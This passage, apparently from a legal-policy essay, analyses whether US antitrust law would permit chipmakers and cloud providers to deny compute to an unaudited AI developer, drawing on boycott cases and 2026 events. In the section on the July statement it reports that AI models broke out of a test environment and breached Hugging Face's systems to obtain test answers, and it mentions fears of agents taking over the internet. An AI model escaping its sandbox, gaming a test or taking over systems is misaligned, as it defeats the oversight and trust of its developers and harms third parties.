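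Neither court decided whether chiropractic was scientific, and a court that treated a compute pact the same way would not need to decide whether S was dangerous. It would ask whether the suppliers had taken contrary evidence seriously, kept their view up to date, and considered something short of cutting S off, such as publishing a warning. A safety body with good scientists and regular reviews could do much better on these questions than the Committee on Quackery did.

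The AMA also argued, independently of the special defence, that doctors' refusal to associate with chiropractors helped patients choose by signalling which treatments were scientific. Patients usually cannot judge the quality of medical care, so they may avoid treatment for fear of fraud or accept treatment that does not work. The Seventh Circuit found this argument "not unpersuasive in the abstract". But the AMA's economist had neither conducted nor read any study of whether the boycott informed anyone, or any survey of whether patients were confused, and the court agreed with the trial judge that the theory was speculative. Suppliers who said that the pact gave businesses the confidence to buy AI services would need sales figures or surveys to support that claim.

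The patient-care defence may no longer exist. The chiropractors asked the Seventh Circuit to abandon it, citing three later Supreme Court decisions, including the decision against the Indiana dentists. The court conceded that those decisions might cast doubt on the defence, but saw no need to decide because the AMA had lost anyway.

### A strike by defence lawyers

In 1983 about 100 private lawyers in Washington, D.C., regularly represented defendants who could not afford a lawyer. The city paid them at most $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour for other work, limits set in 1970. They had lobbied for more, and the mayor had sympathised but said there was no money. On 6 September about 90% of them stopped taking new cases. Within ten days officials believed the criminal justice system was close to collapse, and on 20 September the city council raised the rate to $35.

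The FTC brought a case against the lawyers' association. The administrative judge wanted to dismiss it because city officials thought the higher rates were beneficial. The FTC disagreed, noting that the boycott would cost the city $4 million to $5 million a year, and ordered the lawyers not to repeat it. An appeals court then said that the FTC had to prove market power, since the boycott was partly a political message.

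In *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the boycott was illegal per se, so no proof of market power was needed, though three justices did not join that part of the opinion. Stevens, again writing for the Court, was willing to assume that the old rates were unreasonably low, that poor defendants now had better lawyers, and that the city would not have raised the rates without a boycott. These assumptions did not affect the result, because judges should not assess the "social utility or political wisdom" of price-fixing.

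The lawyers compared themselves to the black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, whose boycott of white merchants the Court had ruled was protected by the First Amendment. Stevens replied that those residents had sought equal treatment and no special advantage, while the lawyers wanted higher pay. The lawyers could lobby for a law raising their fees, but they could not withhold their services until the city passed it.

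Unlike the lawyers' strike, a compute pact need not raise anyone's prices, and chipmakers N and M would be giving up sales to S. They could argue that the lawyers lost because they had fixed a price, and that the Court's comments on good causes should be read with that in mind. This is a reasonable argument against the per se rule, but it does not make safety a justification under the rule of reason, where the engineers' case would still apply. Claiborne County would not help the suppliers much either, because its boycotters were citizens and consumers claiming constitutional rights, while clouds X, Y and Z own stakes in S's competitors and could profit if S failed.

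### College sports and the role of Congress

*National Collegiate Athletic Assn. v. Alston* concerned limits on what colleges could give their athletes. The colleges' association (the NCAA) argued that it was not a commercial enterprise and that its rules served higher education. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that it had regularly refused to make exceptions for restraints with important social objectives, citing the cases of the engineers and the defence lawyers. It had once come close to making an exception, in a 1922 decision on professional baseball, but it had declined to extend that decision to other sports and had acknowledged criticism that it was unrealistic.

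In the Court's view, Congress, not judges, may weigh social aims against competition, even when those aims are important. Congress can exempt an industry, limit the exemption and change it later, and it has done so several times. Without an exemption, judges must apply the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is the best way to allocate resources. So even a judge who was convinced that unaudited AI development was reckless would have to ask how the refusal to supply chips affected competition.

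Parts of the decision are more useful to a compute pact. The Court warned against condemning a type of restraint per se before judges have "considerable experience" with it, which strengthens the argument that compute pacts are too new for the per se rule. The third step of the rule of reason is also easier on defendants than the patient-care defence was, because S would have to prove that a milder measure would be adequate, whereas the AMA had to prove that no milder measure would have been.

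### The best case for a compute pact

Since courts count only benefits to competition, the pact's supporters might begin by presenting safety as product quality. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists among the weaknesses of AI models prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that someone has hidden in material it reads. A bank that buys a vulnerable model gets a worse product, so the pact's audits would improve quality for buyers if they caught the problem.

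Stevens's answer to the engineers is a fairly good reply to this argument. Buyers who care about audits can already choose a signatory, and cutting off S removes an alternative that some buyers may have preferred, without improving the signatories' models. The NCAA argued similarly that unpaid athletes were part of its product, and the U.S. Supreme Court replied that a party cannot "relabel a restraint as a product feature".

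Suppliers would have a better argument if buyers could not tell safe models from unsafe ones. Careful developers would then have higher costs but could not charge more, and careless ones might drive them out of the market. This is a recognised form of market failure and resembles the AMA's theory about patients. The suppliers would need the evidence that the AMA lacked, and would have to explain why publishing the audit results would not solve most of the problem. S might also argue that a benefit to buyers of AI services cannot excuse harm in the market for compute. The Court left that question open in *Alston* because the athletes had not disputed that benefits to sports fans could count.

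Harm to third parties is a harder problem for the reasoning in the engineers' case. If someone used S's model to develop a biological weapon, most victims would not have been S's customers, and those customers would have had little reason to pay extra to protect them. Stevens relied on the assumption that buyers who are free to choose will get a good bargain, but a good bargain does not protect people who are not party to it. He almost certainly considered such people, since a collapsing bridge kills people who never hired an engineer and he expressly mentioned harm to "the public at large". He thought that courts could not protect the public by giving manufacturers monopoly privileges.

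Supporters could also say that competition creates the danger. Felstead describes a race to the bottom in which companies that want to develop AI safely are under pressure to release the next product first. In its charter, OpenAI expresses a similar fear of a competitive race late in AI's development "without time for adequate safety precautions".

This may well be the most accurate account of the problem, but it is the worst one to give a judge. The engineers had also argued that competition would push careful professionals into careless work, and Stevens concluded that the rule of reason does not support a defence "based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Stronger evidence of a dangerous race would therefore make the supporters' case more like the engineers'. The supporters would do better to argue that the pact sets a minimum standard and leaves developers free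 to compete on price, speed and ability. A court might see that as regulating competition, if S could meet the standard without giving up what made it a competitor.

### Whether catastrophic risk is different in kind

Some people think the engineers' case should not settle the matter for AI. Felstead sees possible merit in the view that frontier AI is "different in kind", because its risks are catastrophic, diffuse and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a safety test. But a pause binds only the developers who agree to it, so a court that is lenient towards a pause need not be lenient towards a boycott of a developer who did not agree.

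After a bridge collapses, victims can sue, clients can avoid the engineer and legislators can tighten the rules. A legal system can safely presume that competition is good, even though it sometimes isn't, if it can correct mistakes afterwards. That might be impossible after a large enough disaster. Stevens's worry about an endless list of dangerous products is also less serious if a safety exception covers only products that could plausibly kill millions of people.

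The main difficulty is that judges would have to decide which risks are large and likely enough to justify an exception. They would have to rely on disputed forecasts, and Stevens would not let them make that decision even for buildings, where there was a long record of what goes wrong. The companies asking for the exception might also gain from it. Congress can act before a disaster happens, so the possibility that a disaster would be irreversible is a reason for Congress to act early, but not obviously a reason for chipmakers to act instead.

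Antitrust specialists disagree about how much room existing law leaves for safety justifications. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of them whether agreements among AI firms to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection. One answered that the engineers' case arguably rules out any balancing of safety against competitive harm, and that allowing it would invite arguments based on every other social goal. Another thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Most opposed an exemption and favoured guidance from the agencies. They were not asked about suppliers cutting off an outsider, which is harder to describe as cooperation.

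Courts would probably take the stricter view. None of the Supreme Court's opinions makes an exception for very large harms, and in 2021 the Court repeated its position from the engineers' case without suggesting one. None of these cases involved a risk on the scale that AI developers describe, so a future court could distinguish them, but suppliers who relied on that would take a considerable legal risk. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, though an unlikely one in the near term. If a statute required developers to stop at certain danger thresholds, their compliance would not be a conspiracy. A statute that barred suppliers from serving unaudited developers would let N and M turn S away without any agreement.

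## 1998 to 2026: who must agree, and new suits over joint exclusion policies

Most of the boycotts in the earlier cases needed several competing firms to cooperate. In 1998 the Supreme Court held that one buyer and one seller cannot commit a per se illegal boycott by themselves. This ruling helps a chipmaker that wants to put safety terms in its own contracts, but is much less help to a group that wants to adopt the terms together. Since 2023, several groups of companies with shared policies on offensive content, climate change or misinformation have faced antitrust claims, and federal officials have mostly sided against the companies.

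### A telephone company changes its contractor

Discon removed obsolete telephone equipment for New York Telephone, the local telephone company for much of New York State. New York Telephone bought the service through Materiel Enterprises, a sister company in the NYNEX group. Materiel Enterprises then switched to AT&T Technologies, and Discon went out of business.

Discon said it lost the work because it refused to take part in a fraud. In its account, Materiel Enterprises paid AT&T Technologies more than Discon would have charged. Regulators approved higher charges, so New York Telephone could pass the extra cost on to its subscribers. AT&T Technologies then returned some of the money in a year-end rebate, which Materiel Enterprises shared with NYNEX.

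The trial court dismissed the case. An appeals court thought the switch might be a per se boycott, like the one against the San Francisco appliance shop in *Klor's*, if Materiel Enterprises had no legitimate business reason for it. According to *NYNEX Corp. V. Discon, INC*, a note on the case by the law firm Arent Fox, three regional appeals courts had also applied *Klor's* to a deal between a single retailer and a single manufacturer. Others had refused because such a deal is hard to tell apart from an ordinary exclusive distributorship.

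In *NYNEX Corp. et al. v. Discon, Inc.* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the per se rule against group boycotts did not apply. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that precedent limits the rule "to cases involving horizontal agreements among direct competitors". Discon would have to prove harm to competition, not just its own failure.

Breyer conceded that the scheme had hurt telephone subscribers, but he attributed the harm to New York Telephone's lawful monopoly and the deception of its regulators, not to weaker competition among firms that remove equipment. He also worried that the appeals court's rule could lead to triple damages when a manager hires a relative's firm or drops a supplier after a quarrel, since those decisions also lack a good business reason. Companies might then hesitate to change suppliers even when doing so wouldn't harm competition.

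Discon argued that Materiel Enterprises had a worse motive than most, because it hoped to destroy Discon before Discon could expose the scheme. The U.S. Supreme Court doubted that putting Discon out of business would make its employees less likely to talk. It also thought judges would find it too hard to distinguish a company that hoped for a supplier's failure from one that merely knew it would happen.

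### What remains of Klor's

For Breyer, the important agreement in *Klor's* was the one among the appliance suppliers. A single department store, Broadway-Hale, had threatened the suppliers, but they competed with each other and had agreed to hurt the store's competitor, Klor's. If Broadway-Hale had made a deal with General Electric alone, Klor's would have had to prove harm to competition, which would have been difficult with hundreds of other appliance shops in the area.

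A deal between one supplier and one customer is therefore fairly safe from the per se rule on boycotts, whatever the reason for it. If chipmaker N sells to cloud X on condition that X does not rent the chips to startup S until S accepts the audit, S would have to bring its case under the rule of reason. N could sign the same clause with clouds Y and Z if each decided separately to accept it. But X may want assurance that Y and Z will also refuse S, as the Chevrolet dealers wanted assurance about each other. If N passes such assurances between the clouds, S can argue that the clouds have agreed with each other through N.

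Escaping the per se rule doesn't make the clause lawful, either. X, Y and Z hold 65% of rentable compute, so if all three accepted it, S would have quite good evidence of foreclosure. (The Supreme Court did not decide whether Discon could have shown comparable harm, because that question was outside the appeal it had agreed to hear.)

N and M are direct competitors, so an agreement between them meets Breyer's condition. Meeting it may not be enough, because S competes with neither chipmaker. Breyer did not need to decide whether that matters, since Discon's case involved no horizontal agreement.

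### The advertisers and X

The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), an initiative of the World Federation of Advertisers, dealt with "brand safety", which means keeping advertisements away from content that might embarrass the advertiser. In August 2024, Elon Musk's social network X, formerly Twitter, sued the federation and a group of large advertisers in a Texas federal court. The defendants came to include Mars, CVS, Nestlé and Lego.

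X alleged that the advertisers had violated Section 1 by agreeing, through GARM, to withhold billions of dollars in advertising from it, and that they had acted against their own economic interests. Plaintiffs often make the second claim because a firm that gives up profitable business may be counting on its competitors to do the same. The advertisers replied that each had decided on its own where to advertise, according to The Star's *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026).

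Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit on 26 March 2026. She found that X had alleged neither harm to competition nor antitrust injury, the requirement that a private plaintiff's loss come from what made the conduct anticompetitive. Showing that X might have lost revenue or had to lower its prices was not enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026). If the aim had been to help other social networks, X had not shown that the boycott let them corner the market, according to MLex's *X Corp. sees US antitrust claims against advertisers dismissed* (2026). Both grounds concern harm, so the dismissal did not depend on whether the advertisers had acted separately, as they claimed.

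X has appealed to the Fifth Circuit, which upheld MM Steel's verdict in 2015. Law360's *X Corp. Asks 5th Circ To Revive Advertiser Boycott Suit* quotes X as saying that Boyle "asked the wrong questions and gave the wrong answers". The Justice Department took X's side in August 2026, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). The advertisers answered in November that X had sued only because it lost customers to competitors after Musk bought it, according to Law360's summary of their brief, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*. The appeal was still pending in early December.

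For S, the most important issue in the appeal is who can be injured by a boycott. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, reads Boyle's ruling as holding that a boycott injures a plaintiff, in the legal sense, only if one of the plaintiff's competitors takes part. He thinks this is wrong, because the engineers, the defence lawyers and the dentists all harmed the people they dealt with, not competitors. The American Antitrust Institute, which supports neither side, argues that a court should assume the boycott was unlawful when it considers injury, and decide separately whether the boycott harmed competition. It thinks X's lost sales qualify as an injury under that approach.

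If Boyle's view, as Yun describes it, prevails, S could have trouble suing N and M because neither chipmaker competes with it. S would have a better chance against the cloud providers, which own stakes in its competitors. The antitrust injury requirement applies to private plaintiffs, so it would not stop the government from suing both chipmakers.

X has also got some of what it wanted without winning. Within days of the suit, the federation announced that it would close GARM. On 29 July 2026, four months after Boyle's ruling, it settled with X and promised not to revive GARM or set up anything similar, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026). JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit* reports that the same Texas district court dismissed a parallel suit by Rumble, a video platform, for lack of jurisdiction,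 improper venue and failure to state a claim. The dismissal left Rumble free to try again.

### The FTC and the advertising agencies

The FTC's action on brand safety began with a merger, the advertising agency Omnicom's plan to buy a competitor, Interpublic, for $13.5 billion. Agencies buy advertising space for many clients, so a policy shared by a few agencies can affect a publisher more than any one advertiser's policy. The FTC (2025) alleged that agencies had already coordinated decisions not to advertise on certain websites and apps, partly through industry associations, and that the merger would violate antitrust law.

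Omnicom accepted a consent order, which became final on 26 September 2025. The order bars it from withholding advertising from publishers because of their political or ideological viewpoints unless an individual client expressly tells it to. The order also bars agreements with others that would have the same effect, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), and requires Omnicom to cooperate with FTC investigations.

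The exception for clients' instructions fits well with *NYNEX*. A shoe company can still refuse to advertise on a website it dislikes, but Omnicom cannot make that choice for every client. A cloud provider that refused S under its own policy would resemble the shoe company, while a certifying body that decided for all the providers would be closer to Omnicom.

Omnicom needed the FTC to approve its merger, so it had a strong reason to accept these terms even if it doubted the theory, and no court had to rule on the theory. *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger*, a critique by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, argues that the agency focused on boycotts of politically controversial publishers and neglected more likely harms from the merger.

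In April 2026 the FTC and eight states sued three other agency groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, this time with no merger to block. The FTC's *Dentsu Complaint* (2026) relied directly on Section 1 and on the FTC's own statute. The government alleged that from 2018 the agencies had used trade associations to impose common brand safety standards, partly to target what they called misinformation. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that this "turned competition in the market for ad-buying services on its head", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Ad Agencies Resolve FTC Charges of Illegal Digital Ad Boycotts*.

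All three companies settled at once, and WPP said it neither admitted nor denied the charges. According to the FTC, Havas, another agency, agreed to a similar order in July, after the other orders had become final. The law firm Proskauer calls some of the terms unusually prescriptive, including limits on using political viewpoints or diversity policies as criteria. The terms show what large companies will accept to end a case, and a judge might have ordered less after a trial.

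The investigation behind these cases extended beyond firms that buy advertising. Claims Journal's *FTC Close to Settlements in Ad Boycott Probe, Lawyer Says* (2026) lists among the investigation's subjects Ad Fontes Media, which rates news sources, and Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group that was fighting an FTC demand for information in court. In version D of the worked example, a body that publishes criteria and lets suppliers decide for themselves might also have to spend a lot of money on an investigation, even if it had a good defence.

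### Climate pledges and coal

In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the investment managers BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, alleging that the three had agreed to use their shares in American coal producers to make those companies produce less. Two more states joined the suit later. Together, the three managers owned about 25% to 34% of each of seven producers and smaller shares of two others.

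Much of the evidence was public. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street had all joined climate initiatives whose members promised to work towards net zero emissions. BlackRock and Vanguard joined one initiative on the same day, and State Street joined it a few weeks later. The states said the firms then voted against coal companies' directors or pressed the companies' executives to cut output.

The states said that the agreement violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act, and that the firms had also violated Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits buying or using shares in a way that may substantially lessen competition. The firms replied that they were passive investors, had not agreed on anything and had not harmed competition. At a hearing in June 2025, their lawyers said that the firms had not tried to influence the coal companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock, Vanguard Fight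 High-Stakes Texas Collusion Case* (2025).

On 1 August 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, 2025) begins by saying that antitrust law "does not yield to the prevailing social policy of the day", and cites *Alston*, the college sports case. According to the states, the coal companies' output fell by 18% to 19% between 2019 and 2022 while prices rose by 21% to 25%. Privately held producers in one of the two coal markets increased their output over the same period, which suggests that something other than weak demand was holding back the companies the three firms partly owned.

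The judge's treatment of motive is a problem for a compute pact. Similar behavior alone doesn't prove that firms had an agreement, so a plaintiff needs further evidence. The judge accepted the three firms' "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" as such evidence. By the same reasoning, a cloud provider could help S prove a conspiracy by telling the court that it had cut off S because, like every other supplier, it sincerely feared an AI catastrophe.

 

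As in *Radiant Burners*, though, the ruling only allowed the case to continue. ESG Today reports that the judge noted the states had no direct evidence of a conspiracy, called the circumstantial evidence "a close call" and said the states might never prove their case. The alleged harm, lower output and higher prices, was also very familiar. S would need its own figures to show similar harm.

The Clayton Act claim could matter to clouds X, Y and Z, which own all or part of two signatories. The judge noted that the Supreme Court once found a 23% shareholding large enough to give its owner anticompetitive influence. If a cloud used its shares to push a developer into a pause, or into pressing suppliers to drop S, it might face a claim under Section 7 as well as Section 1.

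Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million while denying that it had broken the law. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, it promised that for five years it would not urge companies to cut carbon emissions or threaten to sell its shares to influence them. An investor acting alone can normally do both, so Vanguard gave up some freedom it would have had under *NYNEX*. BlackRock and State Street have kept fighting the case. In March they asked the judge to remove the claims based on harm to electricity buyers, arguing that those buyers were too far removed from the coal market. The states opposed this in April (Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc* lists the filings). The judge appears to have made no further ruling by December 2026.

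### The Trusted News Initiative

In 2023 Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. once chaired, and several online publishers sued the *Washington Post*, the BBC, Reuters and the Associated Press. They alleged that these organisations had used a partnership called the Trusted News Initiative to collude with each other and with large digital platforms against publishers who disagreed with them about Covid-19 and politics. They said the platforms then removed or restricted the publishers. According to Mondaq, the plaintiffs called this a group boycott under Section 1 and argued that it was unlawful under both the per se rule and the rule of reason. X was among the platforms that allegedly took part, but the plaintiffs did not sue it.

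The arrangement they describe is a lot like version A, in which signatory developers press suppliers to cut off a competitor. The news organisations competed with the plaintiffs for readers, and the platforms controlled something the plaintiffs needed to reach those readers.

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case and suggested that antitrust law does not protect competition between viewpoints. The Justice Department disagreed in its July 2025 *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2025), arguing that the Sherman Act protects "all forms of competition, including competition in information quality", a line quoted in Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Backs RFK Jr.’s Anti-Vaccine Group Case Against News Outlets*. But the Department took no position on the facts or on whether the court should dismiss the case, as Sperry and Gilman (2025) point out in *Antitrust and Collusion on Regulating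 Misinformation*. The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by December 2026.

The department's argument is a problem for supporters of a compute pact who want to present safety as product quality. If news organisations should compete over whose information is most accurate, AI developers should presumably compete over whose models are safest. A joint decision about which models are safe enough would then restrict competition in quality. Calling the pact a minimum standard might not help, since the advertising agencies could have made much the same claim about brand safety.

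### Whether enforcers would treat AI safety the same way

Federal officials opposed the joint policy in all of these disputes. They sued the agencies, supported X's appeal and the states' case against the asset managers, and rejected the news organisations' view of the law. They have given no sign that they would treat a group of companies more leniently because its aim is public-spirited.

Another explanation is that they disliked these particular aims. Conservatives had criticised all the policies. When the coal case survived the motion to dismiss, Ferguson said that the FTC would not stand by while companies raised prices "to advance the agenda of left-wing radicals", according to MLex (2025). An agency that opposes every joint policy with a social aim would have acted the same way here as one that opposes only left-wing policies, so a chipmaker cannot tell from these disputes which kind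 it is dealing with. Officials' statements about AI companies are probably better evidence.

The risk would remain even under a sympathetic federal government. Thirteen states sued the asset managers, and S would have four years to bring its own claim, long enough for a new administration to take office. Several companies in these disputes gave up their joint policies before any court found them unlawful. Suppliers might give in faster, since each loses money by turning S away and could end the lawsuit by selling to it.

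## 2023 to 2026: compute as a means of enforcing AI safety

No court has ruled on a compute pact, and no AI company, chipmaker or cloud provider appears to have publicly proposed one. Researchers have argued since at least 2023 that controlling chips is a good way to control AI, but they have mostly wanted governments to do it. When AI companies began calling for a slower pace in 2026, they asked for new laws and for permission to talk to each other. They largely left it to the government to deal with developers who refuse.

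### Why researchers looked to chips

The US government began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so the idea of controlling AI through hardware was already familiar when researchers applied it to safety. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for governments to check whether a developer had broken rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, inspectors would compare some of these copies with the developer's account of its training, and governments would track who owned the chips.

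Sastry, Heim and colleagues gave a fuller explanation in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but a chip can be in only one place. Authorities can count chips, find the large data centres that hold them, and stop someone from getting more. This is easier because so few companies make the most advanced chips. The paper also warned that badly designed controls could invade privacy and concentrate power. The risk of concentrating power is probably greater if suppliers run the controls, since a cloud company may own part of a competitor of the developer it turns away.

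The published proposal closest to a compute pact is a draft treaty released in 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and track chips to verify members' compliance. Member governments would deny chips to outsiders, the same sanction a compute pact relies on.

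The legal position under the treaty would be completely different, though, if the United States had passed a law to carry it out. Chipmakers N and M would then be obeying that law when they refused to supply startup S. Governments would also need to withhold chips less often than private companies would. A member government can forbid developers in its own territory to train large models, so it has to withhold chips mainly from countries where its laws do not apply. Private companies cannot make laws, so they would have to refuse to supply S even if it were in their own country.

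### The July statement

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it.

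The signers wrote that the world lacked the means to slow AI development deliberately, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to create them. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. The "technical and governance tools" they called for were vaguely worded but could include monitoring chips. Experts told Nolan that the companies wanted a neutral, government-backed system that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. Such a system would deal with developers outside a pact without private companies having to penalize them.

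Officials had already shown that they could restrain a developer without restricting its access to chips. In the two months before the statement, Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials were concerned about its capabilities. These restrictions applied to finished models, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were in internal testing, and one was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release. Someone worried mainly about such accidents would still want some control over development itself, and controlling chips is an obvious way to get it.

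### Amodei's request for a waiver

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which was much more specific. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly that summer, and he feared that a more capable group of agents like the ones in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He did not want to halt training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. His plan had three steps:

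1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this by itself and called on governments to require it of the others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

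The plan does involve denying chips to some developers. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) said of the third step that the United States should seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". But under export controls the government would withhold the chips, and it would do so because of where the developers are, whether or not they accept an audit.

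For the second step, Amodei suggested that the government mediate between the companies, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Anthropic's earlier request was milder. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the company as wanting regulators to issue guidance on what safety coordination current antitrust law permits. Such guidance would explain existing law, while a waiver would let companies do something that the law might forbid. A waiver for conversations would not obviously cover an agreement to slow down, and it would not help suppliers who had agreed to cut S off.

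Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals on 12 September, the day he published them. Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said on 14 September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

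### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies that sell them in a federal court in California. They want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result. They are asking for triple damages and an injunction.

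The subscribers allege a slowdown, not a boycott. They say that the companies they buy from agreed to offer a worse product, whereas S would say that its would-be suppliers had agreed to sell it nothing. An earlier article in Lawfare explained why a slowdown is legally risky even if nobody is excluded. Agreements between competitors to limit output are among the few that courts condemn per se, and a detailed agreement about when to release products could look like one.

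The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer and his rivals' replies were the acceptance. According to Stan, they also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that the companies' decision to go ahead without one proves intent.

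The claim that there was an agreement is probably the weakest part of the case. Altman and the others could think that the industry should slow down without promising Amodei that they would. Lehane's statement is better evidence because he was describing joint work, but that work may have been about safety testing rather than pace, and SpaceXAI was apparently not involved. The plaintiffs also sued only six days after the essay, which left very little time for anyone's subscription to get worse.

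S would start with proof the subscribers don't have, because a compute pact would be in writing. The plaintiffs' use of the waiver request is also relevant to suppliers. Asking regulators before doing something risky is usually sensible, but a company that asks and then goes ahead without an answer may have created evidence against itself.

The subscribers do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and the engineers' loss in 1978 gives them little reason to. They also accept that the companies may ask Congress or federal agencies for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. But their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between very powerful companies. In 1941 the Supreme Court raised a similar objection to the dress manufacturers' private tribunals. As of early December 2026, the judge appears not to have ruled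 on any of these arguments.

### Hostility to an exemption

Some senators had taken up the question before Amodei did. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that at one stage in 2026 they had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill. In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported a proposed bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate joint work on AI security. Such work is much easier to exempt than a refusal to supply, because S loses nothing when two developers warn each other about a security flaw.

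On 15 September, three days after the essay, FTC chairman Ferguson responded to the companies' requests by saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while also lobbying for new regulations. In his view, they were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, described this as the first public sign of the administration's view of the idea. Ferguson did not name Anthropic and said he was giving his personal opinion.

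President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation, and has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to the Associated Press. In October the administration dismissed the exemption request as "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. (In business slang, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out.) Law360 says the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, which is considerably more than the narrow waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay. Either the companies asked for more in private than he did in public, or other people overstated the request.

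The request for an exemption also drew criticism from outside the administration. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse and suggested how to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

Ferguson worried that regulations might keep new companies out indirectly, for instance if small developers could not afford to comply. A compute pact would keep S out directly, by denying it chips, so he would probably be at least as worried about one. But he also noted that Trump would set federal AI policy, and the administration does not oppose all joint safety practices. According to Amodei, the White House's own voluntary accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. Officials may object mainly to arrangements that companies design for themselves, and might accept a supply restriction that the government designed. This is speculative,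 since no official appears to have discussed such a restriction in public.

Ferguson's opinion may come to matter more. In October he became a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that is supposed to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic that month for documents about their safeguards and recent security incidents, and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is looking for violations of consumer protection law, not illegal coordination, but it also enforces antitrust law and will now see some of what these companies say internally about safety.

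### Guidance short of an exemption

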